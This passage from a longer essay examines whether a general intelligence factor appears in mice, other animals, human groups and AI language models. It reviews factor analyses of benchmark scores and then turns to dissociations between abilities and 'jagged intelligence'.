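Serpico and Frixione also doubt that a general-purpose mechanism is the right way to emulate human behaviour. They have in mind Wang's NARS, a design in which a single general reasoning system can call on specialised programs. Their doubts rest on evidence about brains, but that evidence matters little here because, by their own definition, a project that only emulates human intelligence can use mechanisms that no human has. Since 2018, developers have also produced language models with a wide range of skills by applying much the same training method to all kinds of text. This success is a good reason to doubt Serpico and Frixione's engineering advice,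 even if they are right about the brain.

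## Whether the pattern appears in animals and in groups

Animals and human groups are useful test cases because each resembles a person in some respects and a machine in others. Mice have nervous systems much like ours but no language or schooling, so if they show the positive correlations, human culture can't be necessary to produce them. A committee has language and schooling but no brain of its own. If groups show the correlations for reasons unrelated to their members' abilities, a single brain isn't necessary either.

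### A general factor in mice

Psychologists looked for a general factor in rats, mice and chicks in the 1930s and 1940s. They relied mainly on mazes, so a sense of direction alone could have explained any correlations. Matzel, Han and colleagues (2003), in *Individual Differences in the Expression of a “General” Learning Ability in Mice*, used a more varied battery. Their 56 mice had to learn that a signal comes before a shock, how to avoid something unpleasant, which route leads through a maze, which smell marks food, and where a platform is hidden under water. These tasks involve different senses and motives, so neither hunger nor good eyesight would help with all of them.

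One component accounted for 38 percent of the variance. For five tasks, the earlier formula for equal correlations gives an average correlation of between 0.22 and 0.23, almost the same as among the nine British tests in UK Biobank. However, random scores for 56 mice would also produce a first component of a little under 30 percent, because the first component is the combination of tests that happens to vary most in the sample. A later study of 241 mice with the same battery is better evidence, because it again gave 38 percent and random scores would produce only about 24 percent in a sample of that size.

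*The causes of variation in learning and behavior* (Sauce and Matzel, 2013) points out that many laboratories use inbred animals, which are genetically almost identical. The 2003 study used genetically varied mice, so there were more differences between the animals for a general factor to summarise.

Follow-up experiments ruled out some simple explanations for the factor. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) describes one in which Louis Matzel's team took 21 further measures of 43 mice, including swimming speed, balance, grip strength and reactions to stress. General activity, physical abilities and fear did not explain the factor, although mice with higher scores explored more. Drugs that reduce anxiety made mice explore more without improving their learning, so boldness doesn't seem to be the cause. The factor was most closely related to selective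 attention, and training the animals' working memory raised their factor scores, mainly by improving attention. This fits process overlap theory, in which tests correlate because they share executive processes.

The mouse factor may still be narrower than the human one. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a 2022 study of a wild bird, warns that results resembling g can appear when every task relies on the same mechanism, such as associative learning. All five of Matzel's tasks involve learning, so the concern is reasonable. However, the mouse factor also predicted performance on two reasoning problems, which required working out what a new item meant by eliminating the alternatives and searching a complex maze efficiently.

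### Differences within a species and between species

Burkart and colleagues likewise distinguish g, which describes differences within a species, from G, which describes differences between species. Either can exist without the other. For example, two tests could be uncorrelated within every species, while species with a higher average on one always have a higher average on the other. If the differences between species are as large as those within them, a researcher who pools all the animals will find a correlation of 0.5. The researcher could not infer from this correlation whether a chimpanzee that is good at one test is better than other chimpanzees at the second.

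The review covers both kinds of study, along with some that mix them.

| Comparison | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rhesus macaques | 30 animals, 6 tasks | One component, 48% of variance |
| Chimpanzees, 2010 | 106 animals, 15 tasks | Two factors, no clear g |
| Chimpanzees, 2014 | 99 animals, 13 tasks | General factor |
| New Zealand robins | 16 birds, 6 tasks | One component, 34% of variance |
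| Primate species | 62 species, 5 measures | One component, 65% of variance |
| Seven primate species, pooled | 99 animals, 17 tasks | Neither g nor G |

The evidence within species is weaker than the table suggests. Random scores for 16 birds on six tasks would give a first component explaining about a third of the variance, so the robins' 34 percent is weak evidence by itself. The negative results are also hard to interpret. The 2010 study found no single general factor in 105 two-year-old children either, so its method might have missed one in chimpanzees too. Or the children may have been too young to show one, since mutualism predicts weaker correlations early in life. The 2014 study's results held up when 86 of the 99 chimpanzees took the tests again two years later.

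The results across species are more consistent. Researchers scored the 62 species on innovation, social learning, tool use, extracting hidden food and deceiving others. Species with larger brains tended to have a higher G. Burkart and colleagues take this as evidence that general intelligence evolved, since separate specialised skills would not obviously require a larger brain. But a species' average doesn't show how its members differ from one another.

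The average correlation between tasks is a better guide than the percentages. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Poirier and colleagues found an average of about 0.19 across 555 correlations between cognitive measures in animals, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.29. They considered this fairly weak support for general intelligence. With six tasks, an average correlation of 0.19 still produces a first component that explains 32 percent of the variance, so the percentages make the animal results look much closer to the human ones than they are.

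Measurement error probably accounts for some of the gap. *Linking cognition to ecology in wild sympatric mouse lemur species* (2021) found no general factor. When 11 animals repeated its string-pulling task, their first times didn't predict their second. As Spearman argued, measurement error lowers correlations. If two tests each have a reliability (the correlation between repeated measurements) of 0.4, a true correlation of 0.5 between the abilities will appear as only 0.2.

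Upbringing may also matter. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* reports no significant correlations between tasks, and a first component that explains only 20.4 percent of the variance. Laboratory mice grow up in almost identical conditions, whereas wild animals may learn to specialise in different things. Burkart and colleagues argue that such specialisation can hide a general ability, much as differences in how agents divide a resource can cancel the effect of having more of it. Whether animals are wild or captive doesn't fully predict the result, though. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reports a general factor in pigeons, while the robins that gave a positive result were wild.

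### Positive correlations without a general ability

Even a strong general factor in animals would not show that they have a general ability. Arden and Zietsch (2017), in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, propose that harmful mutations could produce the correlations between test scores that give rise to such a factor. Random changes to a complex system usually make it work worse, so a mutation that affects several abilities will tend to impair all of them. Animals with more such mutations will then do worse on most tests, even if every ability has its own specialised mechanism. They therefore predict that test scores will all correlate positively (a "positive manifold") in most animal species, whether or not those species have general intelligence.

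They support this with evidence that people with longer stretches of DNA in which both parental copies are identical tend to score lower on cognitive tests. Harmful recessive variants have their full effect only when both copies carry them, which is more likely in these people. The finding fits the explanation but doesn't show how much of the positive manifold the explanation accounts for.

As in the Fly-Q argument, what makes individuals differ need not be part of how they solve problems. For example, mutations could explain why one mouse learns faster than another without explaining how mice learn.

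G would need a different explanation. Arden and Zietsch suggest that species may differ in brain size or in the insulation of their nerve fibres, either of which could affect many abilities. They add that results also depend on how well a task suits an animal's body and habitat. *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (Shuker, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) makes the related objection that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction and not a trait of the animals.

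In another commentary on the review, Ruben Arslan and colleagues suggest testing the mutation explanation with genetically uniform animals, which should show weaker correlations if the explanation is right. The review includes one study close to this test, which used 56 mice of an inbred strain and found that the first component explained 31 percent of the variance. That is only slightly more than chance would give with five tasks. The sample also combined young and old mice, and because age lowered general performance, it could have produced correlations without any genetic differences.

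The animal evidence suggests that positive correlations probably don't require language, schooling or familiarity with written tests. It can't show whether they require a brain, because all these animals have one. The animals also all have genes, and inherited mutations could cause the correlations by disrupting growth in many places at once. Programs don't inherit mutations, so this possible cause would not apply to them.

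### The collective factor in groups

In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues reported a general factor in groups, which they called collective intelligence, or c. They gave 40 groups of three people five tasks to do together: visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral dilemmas, negotiating and setting priorities. The first factor explained 43 percent of the variance in the groups' scores. In a second study, with 152 groups of two to five people and ten tasks, it explained 44 percent.

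Some correlation between group tasks would be unsurprising. If a group's score were the average of its members' scores, randomly formed groups would show the same correlations between tasks as individuals do. The collective factor would then be closely related to the members' IQ. If every pair of tests correlated at 0.3, the members' average score on even one test taken individually should correlate at about 0.45 with the group's total on five tasks.

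Woolley's team found a much weaker link. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) reports that the collective factor correlated at only 0.15 with the members' average IQ and 0.19 with the highest IQ in the group. It was more closely related to how evenly the members shared the conversation and how well they could read emotions from photographs of people's eyes. Groups with more women also did better, which the researchers attributed to women's higher average scores on the eyes test.

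The factor also predicted performance on new tasks, correlating at 0.52 with how well the first set of groups played draughts against a computer and at 0.28 with how well the second set completed an architectural design task. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* reports a later experiment by members of the same team, in which the first factor explained 49 percent of the variance in groups that met face to face and 41 percent in groups that communicated only by text.

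### Reanalyses and failed replications

*g versus c*, which reviews 19 samples, reports that every attempt involving Woolley or her co-authors reproduced the collective factor, while every independent attempt failed at least partly. Barlow and Dennis, for example, tested 86 groups and found that only three of the six correlations between their tasks were positive. In 2017, Credé and Howardson reanalysed six samples from four studies and concluded that the data didn't support a general factor that explains much of the variation across a wide range of group tasks.

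Across 12 samples in *g versus c*, 163 of 171 correlations were positive, though more than half of all the correlations were between 0 and 0.3. Whether they establish a factor depends partly on the standard used. Woolley's team required the first factor to explain 30 to 50 percent of the variance, but even with three unrelated tasks, the first component would explain at least a third.

Bates and Gupta accept that groups have a general factor but explain it differently. In their studies, also from 2017, the members' average IQ accounted for around 80 percent of the differences in group IQ. They had only 106 groups in total, but their result fits the simple averaging model much better than Woolley's. The choice of tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Bates and Gupta used more tasks like those in ordinary IQ tests, where a group can succeed if one member knows the answer and the others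 accept it. Planning a shopping trip or settling a moral dilemma may depend more on how members work together.

The predictive results are also uncertain. *g versus c* pooled the available studies and found that the collective factor correlated at 0.26 with performance on separate tasks, while members' average IQ correlated at only 0.06. But the second figure comes from five samples, and three earlier meta-analyses of group performance had found an average correlation of 0.28 for members' IQ.

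In 2021, Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, published a much larger analysis of 22 of their own studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27, close to the 0.29 for individual tests in Carroll's survey, and the collective factor explained 44 percent of the variance. With a sample this large, the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. But Rowe and colleagues object that the analysis covered only studies using the team's own test battery and left out most of the work that had reached different conclusions. The analysis therefore shows that the pattern is reliable with those tests, but not that it holds for group tasks in general.

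Later work hasn't settled the matter. Rowe and colleagues tested 85 students in 29 groups and found that two factors, roughly fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge, fitted better than one. With so few groups, the number of factors is very uncertain. Rowe and colleagues also cite a review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues, who found a single factor for well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles, but several for open-ended ones. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, a 2025 study of pairs, gives cognitive ability and confidence about equal importance and social sensitivity less. It also notes that most people score near the top of the eyes test, so the test may not distinguish well between them.

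So far, there is good evidence that groups' scores on many tasks correlate positively, but not that a single factor covers all kinds of group work or that it is largely separate from the members' IQ. Its separateness from IQ matters most for whether the pattern depends on human biology. If Bates and Gupta are right, groups' scores correlate mainly because their members' scores do, but if Woolley's team is right, differences in communication can produce a general factor without corresponding differences in individual intelligence. The factor would then have a cause outside any single brain, though the groups would still consist entirely of people.

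## Whether AI systems show a general factor

Unlike human groups, AI systems contain no brains, although today's language models learned largely from text that people wrote. If AI systems' scores on different tasks also correlate positively, then a positive manifold doesn't require biology.

To look for a general factor in AI systems, researchers treat each system as a person and each benchmark as a test, then analyse the scores as psychologists analyse human test scores. They find a general factor across benchmarks, but like g in humans, it doesn't show why the scores correlate.

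Researchers also need to know how large a factor could arise by chance. In parallel analysis, they shuffle each benchmark's scores among the AI systems, which breaks any link between benchmarks. They do this thousands of times and accept a factor only if it explains more variance than the corresponding factor in nearly all of the shuffled datasets.

### The first studies, from 2023 and 2024

The earliest studies covered systems that are now obsolete. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that the average correlation between the tasks was 0.56. Burnell's team settled on three factors, named language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The factors correlated with one another (comprehension at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling),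 so there could have been a general factor above them. With only 29 systems, the three-factor structure fitted the data poorly by the usual standards.

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac used a much larger public ranking of language models. In an early version, they analyzed 1,232 models and found a general factor that accounted for 85 percent of the variance. For the published version, they started with 3,862 models and removed nearly redundant ones, which left 591. The average correlation between the 12 tests was 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance.

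Ilić and Gignac also interpreted the factor more cautiously in the published version. They had assigned the tests to four human abilities, including fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't get an acceptable fit when they kept the four separate. The structure that fit had a general factor and one narrower factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. According to Krakauer, they concluded that the scores justify claims about achievement rather than intelligence, because the factor resembled crystallised knowledge and they found little evidence of fluid reasoning. This makes sense for systems that have read more than any person could. A high score may show that a system has already learned how to do a task, and the correlations don't show how well it would handle an unfamiliar one.

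### Krakauer's analysis of 39 systems

Krakauer's own table covers 14 benchmarks and 39 systems released between February 2019 and December 2025. Fewer than half the cells contain a score, because developers stop reporting old benchmarks and the newest ones didn't exist when the early systems came out. Eight benchmarks have enough systems in common to compare. All 28 correlations between them are positive, and they average 0.82.

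The main analysis uses the 19 systems that have scores on five benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The first component explains 90 percent of the variance. In shuffled tables of the same size, it explains more than 41 percent only one time in 20, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

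Progress over time is a more plausible explanation for the correlations, since newer systems tend to be better at everything. Krakauer therefore fitted a straight line to the scores on each benchmark by release date and analyzed only each system's distance above or below the line. Release date accounted for between 47 and 72 percent of the variance in each benchmark. After this adjustment, the correlations were still all positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component explained 77 percent of the remaining variance. A system that was unusually good at mathematics for its release date was usually also good at programming for that date.

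The result depends on the benchmarks, though. When Krakauer added MMLU-Pro, a harder test of knowledge, only nine systems had a complete set of scores, and the first component explained 62 percent of the variance. Scores on MMLU-Pro and HumanEval correlated at 0.04.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened. He divides the systems into four periods and analyses each one separately, using four benchmarks.

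| Period | Systems | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

His explanation is that developers at first all built larger networks and trained them on more text, and then began to specialise. The last period includes the first reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. In this period, a second component seems to separate systems that are strong in difficult mathematics from those strong in recalling knowledge.

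The evidence for this decline is weak. With seven systems and four benchmarks, the first component explains 64 percent of the variance in one out of 20 shuffled tables, and with four systems it would do so more often. Krakauer says that four systems are too few to confirm a second component, and his parallel analysis didn't support one in any of the larger groups.

He is more confident about the middle two periods, where the share falls from 92 to 77 percent on the five-benchmark battery. He calls this a real divergence between systems because there is almost no trend over time within a period. But each period has only seven systems with complete scores. The fall corresponds to a drop in the average correlation from about 0.89 to 0.72, and for any one pair of benchmarks, a difference that large between two groups of seven could easily be chance. The earlier period also lasted 13 months and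 the later one only six, so general progress had more time to spread the earlier systems apart.

Krakauer then tests for trade-offs between skills by removing the first component, the general factor, from the 19 systems' scores. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks are then negative, and the average is −0.24. He concludes that, apart from general ability, systems trade one skill for another. However, arithmetic alone would produce this average. The first component weights all five benchmarks almost equally, so each system's five remaining scores must add up to nearly zero, and a system above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on another. If K benchmarks all correlate equally, the remaining scores correlate at exactly −1/(K − 1), which is −0.25 for five benchmarks.

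MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlate at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. Each pair could reflect a narrower ability below the general factor, like the broad abilities in the human hierarchy, but 19 systems are too few to be sure.

Krakauer reports that the general factor changed direction when DeepSeek V3 joined the sample, and he links this to systems handing some of their work to tools such as code interpreters. The change was only 6.4 degrees, so the benchmark weights barely changed. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the full sample moves the factor by nearly as much, so the shift may reflect that one system more than AI systems in general.

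### A larger sample and three tests from psychology

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used a more complete set of scores, from 156 language models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75 percent of the total variance. Every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. Because this is a factor rather than a principal component, 75 percent implies an average correlation of about 0.75 between benchmarks.

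Haznitrama and colleagues take the result as a sign that popular benchmarks are redundant. They adapted three psychological tests to measure more basic abilities and named the collection NeuroCognition. The first is Raven's matrices, in text and picture versions. In the second, the system searches boxes for hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes it could already have ruled out. In the third, it has to work out from feedback which rule to sort cards by, such as colour or shape, and the rule changes without warning.

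Ten AI systems were given tests designed for people. Their combined scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on 11 ordinary benchmarks, so systems that do well on the benchmarks also tend to do well on the human tests. The estimate is imprecise because only ten systems were tested, and the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97.

Not all of the separate tests followed this pattern. Scores on the picture version of the matrices correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. In people, such matrices are closely related to g, so this would be a striking difference if it held up. But with ten systems, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.7. The picture matrices correlated more strongly, at 0.87, with ARC-AGI-2, a version of Chollet's puzzle benchmark, but only six systems had both scores. Haznitrama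 and colleagues argue that the tests measure something ordinary benchmarks miss. They may well be right, but showing this would require testing many more systems.

### Which factor structure fits best

Most of these studies analyse total scores, which don't show how a system answered individual questions. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 88 million individual answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available language models that closed in March 2025. The answers came from 4,287 systems on six benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues repeatedly drew random sets of questions and compared six possible factor structures.

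| Structure | Misfit to the correlations | Prediction of unseen answers |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, uncorrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general factor that acts through benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated benchmark factors, no general factor | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor plus uncorrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
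| A general factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Lower misfit is better. The prediction figure is the chance that a structure gives a higher probability of success to a correct answer than to an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The most complicated structure, with correlated benchmark factors as well as a general one, fits the correlations best but predicts unseen answers badly, which suggests that it is flexible enough to fit accidental features of the data. Hardy and colleagues prefer a bifactor structure, in which the benchmark factors are uncorrelated and each answer depends on a general ability and a second ability that matters only for that benchmark. A structure with completely separate benchmark factors predicts equally well, since a system's other answers on the same benchmark already provide most of the information, but it can't explain why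 the benchmarks correlate.

Even the bifactor structure leaves a lot unexplained. It scores 0.80 on another common measure of fit, where researchers usually want at least 0.95. The more flexible structures also continued to fit well when Hardy and colleagues randomly assigned questions to the wrong benchmarks, so a benchmark's name is an incomplete guide to what its questions have in common. Some questions from different benchmarks remained linked in ways that none of the six structures could explain. Differences in how well systems follow the required answer format, for example, could produce such links even if no one meant to measure that.

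The general factor in these data rises strongly and consistently with the number of parameters, the numbers that a network learns during training. Some training choices affect narrower abilities instead. Systems trained for conversation scored much higher on the factor specific to following instructions, but lower on the one specific to reasoning about long stories. Hardy and colleagues suspect a trade-off, but their data can't rule out that developers chose different kinds of system for this training.

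### A single score in practice

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses the correlations between benchmarks to calculate a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index gives each system one capability value, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, for how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

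On a benchmark with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 1, systems with capabilities of 2, 3 and 5 should score 27, 50 and 88 percent. Epoch chooses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known scores. Epoch can then compare an old system with a new one even if they never took the same benchmark, as long as other systems and benchmarks connect them.

The index assumes that one dimension is enough, so it can't be evidence for a general factor. Under that assumption, two systems with the same index value have the same expected score on every benchmark, whether it tests chemistry or programming. The bifactor structure uses a very similar curve but relaxes the assumption by adding a second ability for each benchmark. In Hardy and colleagues' comparison, this raised the prediction figure from 0.90 to 0.95. A single dimension therefore captures most of what can be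 predicted, and the extra dimensions improve prediction moderately.

In a 2024 analysis, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found a similar pattern. According to Kearns, the first component explained about 80 percent of the variance in 77 systems' scores on seven benchmarks, and the first three together explained 96.7 percent. A single number would be enough to track progress over several years, but someone choosing between two similar systems for a particular job would have more reason to look at the other components.

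Single scores are also least reliable at the top of the ranking, which gets the most attention. When Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the leaderboard by their estimate of the general factor, the new order correlated at 0.86 with the original, but only one of the systems in the original top 1 percent stayed in the top 1 percent.

### Whether the factor is only a measure of size

Kearns argues that the general factor in AI systems is mostly a stand-in for parameter count. Developers can set this number before training, and it helps predict scores on most tasks, but people have no equivalent. The thesis uses 4,395 systems from the same leaderboard and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of varied puzzles such as detecting sarcasm and following a series of swaps.

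Kearns controlled for model size in the same way that Krakauer controlled for release date. Kearns fitted a curve that predicts the score on each task from the number of parameters, then correlated the residuals. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size accounts for part of the positive manifold, but a fairly strong one remains without it.

Kearns then builds size into the factor analysis. In this "structured capabilities" approach, each ability is partly a function of size and partly independent of it:

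ability = w · log(parameters) + remainder

Each score depends on the abilities and on an error specific to the task. Kearns also corrects for the S-shaped relationship between ability and score, since a multiple-choice score can't go above 100 percent and seldom falls far below the score expected from guessing.

Without the S-shaped correction or the size term, one factor explains 72 percent of the variance that the tasks share. With both, the three largest factors explain 41, 36 and 14 percent, and Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion created by size. But Kearns also reports that with the correction alone, the figures are 41, 37 and 14 percent, so nearly all of the change comes from the correction. The factors in these analyses can also correlate with one another, as Burnell's did, so a general factor could be present in those correlations.

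Two other results are evidence that the factor isn't only size. Size explains only about 47 percent of the variance in the dominant factor. Kearns also tried to predict the highest scores on each task from the lower scores on that task and the systems' results on the other 18. The average error was 3.56 with size alone, 1.47 with principal components and 1.16 with the structured approach. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, but both were far better than size alone, so scores on other tasks contain a lot of information about a system that its size doesn't.

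### Why 90 percent and 45 percent are not comparable

The first component's share of the variance depends on the number of tests, as its formula shows. Krakauer's 90 percent for AI systems and the 45 percent or so that psychologists find in people therefore don't show that AI systems have twice as much general intelligence. Average correlations are easier to compare.

| Sample | Tests | Average correlation |
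|---|---|---|
| People, Carroll's survey | many batteries | 0.29 |
| 29 language models, Burnell's team | 27 | 0.56 |
| 591 language models, Ilić and Gignac | 12 | 0.73 |
| 4,395 language models, Kearns | 19 | 0.64 |
| The same, with size removed | 19 | 0.48 |
| 156 language models, Haznitrama and colleagues | 10 | about 0.75 |
| 19 language models, Krakauer | 5 | about 0.88 |
| The same, with release date removed | 5 | 0.71 |

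The gap is mostly due to higher correlations between tests among AI systems than among humans, and the number of tests explains little of it. Five human tests with an average correlation of 0.29 would give a first component that accounts for 43 percent of the variance, less than half of Krakauer's figure.

Measurement error accounts for some of the difference. Many benchmarks contain hundreds or thousands of questions, while a psychologist may have only a few minutes for each test. If human tests have a reliability of 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.29 between two of them corresponds to a true correlation of 0.41.

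The range of ability in the sample probably matters more. Psychologists usually compare people of similar age, whereas Krakauer's 19 systems run from Llama 2, released in July 2023, to reasoning models released more than a year later. A sample of people that mixed young children, teenagers and adults would also show very high correlations. Suppose that two tests correlate at 0.3 within each age group, and that the groups' averages vary twice as much as the people within a group, by the same amount on every test. The correlation in the whole sample is then

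(0.3 + 2²) / (1 + 2²) = 0.86

With five such tests, the first component would explain 89 percent of the variance, although nothing about the people or the tests has changed. A figure of 90 percent could therefore come from an ordinary human level of correlation combined with an unusually wide range of ability, though this doesn't prove that AI systems would look like people in a narrower sample.

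### Rival explanations

The correlations could come from a common mechanism, such as a way of finding rules that systems use on many kinds of task and that works better in some systems than in others. They could also have other causes, each of which needs a different test.

Differences in training compute are the most obvious explanation for a general factor. Kearns controlled for the number of parameters, but this doesn't rule out compute, which also depends on how much text a system learned from. Researchers would need to compare systems that had the same compute but different designs or training methods. If the systems that were better at mathematics no longer tended to be better at programming, differences in compute would explain the factor. If the correlation remained, some other difference between the systems would have to explain it. Compute can also act through a common mechanism,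 since a larger network may learn better general methods.

Krakauer mentions shared training data as another possible cause, because developers all use large, overlapping collections of text from the internet. Data that every system shared equally couldn't make the systems differ, so it couldn't create correlations by itself. But it could do so indirectly if all developers use a similar mix of subjects, because a system that learns from more text would then improve in every subject at once. This is the resource-allocation model with a varying total and nearly fixed shares. An experiment could test whether the correlations come from this standard mix or from learning in one subject helping with another. It would train many small networks of the same design on the same amount of text, but vary the shares of mathematics, code and history independently. If networks trained on more code also did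 better at mathematics, learning one subject would be helping with another. If performance in each subject depended only on that subject's share of the text, the usual positive correlations would be a result of the standard mix.

Researchers have tested release date more directly than any other rival explanation, and Krakauer's 77 percent shows that a steady trend over time can't fully explain the results. His straight lines can't capture sudden jumps, such as the arrival of reasoning models. On the other hand, if a common mechanism has improved over the years, removing the trend also removes part of its effect. A better test would compare dozens of systems released within a few months of each other, but Krakauer had seven.

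Many systems in the large samples are closely related. Developers often take an existing system and train it a little further, merge it with another, or compress it, and the leaderboard lists every version separately. In the extreme case of a sample with 100 versions of one strong system and 100 versions of one weak one, nearly every pair of benchmarks would correlate almost perfectly, but the sample would contain only two independent cases. To address this, researchers can keep one system from each family, or calculate correlations within and between families separately. Ilić and Gignac partly addressed it by cutting their sample to 591, and they still found a strong general factor. Hardy and colleagues account for who contributed each system in some of their analyses, but not when they compare the six factor structures. Kearns treats all 4,395 systems as independent, although they share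 only 64 architectures.

The choice of benchmarks can also inflate the factor. Nearly all the benchmarks in these studies consist of written questions with answers that are easy to check, and all of Kearns's tasks are multiple choice. Skill in handling that format would raise scores across the benchmarks. To test this, researchers would have to include very different tasks, such as interpreting pictures or controlling a robot, and see whether the correlations persist. The 0.09 for picture matrices is a hint that they might not.

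Developers also tune their systems to popular benchmarks, sometimes by training on similar questions. A developer with a large budget can do this for all the benchmarks at once, which would raise the scores together without improving anything else. The best check is to write new tests, keep them private until the systems have finished training, and see how well the factor from public benchmarks predicts the results. If tuning were the main cause of the factor, the prediction would fail. NeuroCognition comes closest to such a check, since developers have had little reason to train for sorting cards or searching boxes. Its correlation of 0.86 with ordinary benchmarks is evidence against tuning as the main cause. However, the matrices and the card test are decades old, so the systems' training data probably includes descriptions of them.

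Even if the correlations survived all these checks, many small, overlapping causes could still explain them, as Thomson showed for people. Finding a common mechanism requires experiments on individual systems. An engineer could weaken one component of a network and see whether mathematics, programming and reading comprehension all get worse in proportion to their loadings on the general factor. Kearns recommends intervening on the circuits behind particular abilities as a next step, because leaderboard data can't establish what causes the scores.

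## Abilities that come apart in AI systems

Correlations between benchmarks show which AI systems do better than others, but not whether a system that excels at one task is even adequate at another. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects thinking, have long worked with people who perform well on one ability and poorly on another that normally accompanies it. They call this pattern a dissociation.

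### What neuropsychologists infer from dissociations

In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, long known only as H.M., to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could form almost no lasting new memories, but he could still repeat a short list of digits about as well as other people, and his IQ was above average. This is a single dissociation, because one person lost one ability and kept another.

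A single dissociation is weak evidence that two abilities rely on separate mechanisms. For example, remembering something for an hour might use the same resource as remembering it for ten seconds, but need more of it. Losing part of that resource would then severely impair performance on the harder task but not the easier one.

A double dissociation adds a second patient with the opposite pattern. Around 1970, Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described a patient, K.F., who could reliably repeat only one or two spoken digits but had normal long-term learning. If both kinds of memory depended on one quantity, the patient with more of it would do at least as well on both tasks. H.M. did better on one and K.F. on the other, so no single quantity can explain their scores. This doesn't prove that the brain has two separate memory systems, because one system with several parts could produce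 the same result if damage affected the parts differently.

Even without an injury, a person can be strong in one ability and weak in others that usually correlate with it. The linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli studied Christopher, a British man who knew at least fifteen languages, although his nonverbal test scores were far below average and he couldn't live independently. Psychologists call people with such isolated talents savants.

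Milder unevenness is common. If two tests correlate at r, the gap between a person's two standardised scores has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − r)). When r = 0.3, this standard deviation is 1.18, and about one person in 11 has standardised scores that differ by 2 or more, so a large gap alone is not evidence that anything unusual has happened.

### Why the logic is weaker for trained networks

Neuropsychologists assume that their patients' brains were organised in much the same way before the damage, and that the damage only took something away. These assumptions rarely hold for two AI systems. Their developers trained them separately, often on different data, and neither is a damaged version of the other. If one is better at programming and the other at office work, the developers may simply have trained them on different things.

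Engineers can come closer to the neuropsychologist's method by disabling parts of a single network, but a double dissociation still wouldn't prove that the network has separate modules. In the 1990s, David Plaut and Tim Shallice trained a small network to produce the meanings of written words. Damage to one set of connections impaired its performance more on abstract words than on concrete ones, and severe damage to another set did the reverse, although neither set was reserved for one kind of word. Concrete words have richer meanings in the network, so they depended more on a circuit that cleaned up its first, rough answers.

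If any system can do A but not B, then doing A doesn't require the ability to do B. One example is enough, regardless of how the system works. A pocket calculator can do arithmetic but can't use language, so arithmetic doesn't require language, even though the two go together closely in schoolchildren. Similarly, an AI system that solved olympiad problems but couldn't run a simple errand would refute the idea that the first ability guarantees the second in every agent, though that idea would still be a good rule of thumb for people.

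### Moravec's paradox and jagged intelligence

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could play draughts and solve intelligence-test problems at an adult level but couldn't see or move as well as a one-year-old. He explained this pattern, which became known as Moravec's paradox, by arguing that perception and movement had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning over a very short time. People find seeing and walking easy because they have evolved to do them well, so their sense of what is easy is a poor guide to what is easy for a machine.

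The paradox describes where machines were weak at the time, and they need not stay weak there. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6 percent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 also beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots. Controlling a simulated robot is still a much simpler test than working in a real kitchen, and these figures don't include a human score.

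Andrej Karpathy coined the term "jagged intelligence" in 2024 for the more general pattern, in which AI systems do some things extremely well by human standards and fail badly at others, often unpredictably. According to The Indian Express, he contrasted this with humans, saying that many of the brain's abilities are "all highly correlated and improve linearly all together, from birth to adulthood".

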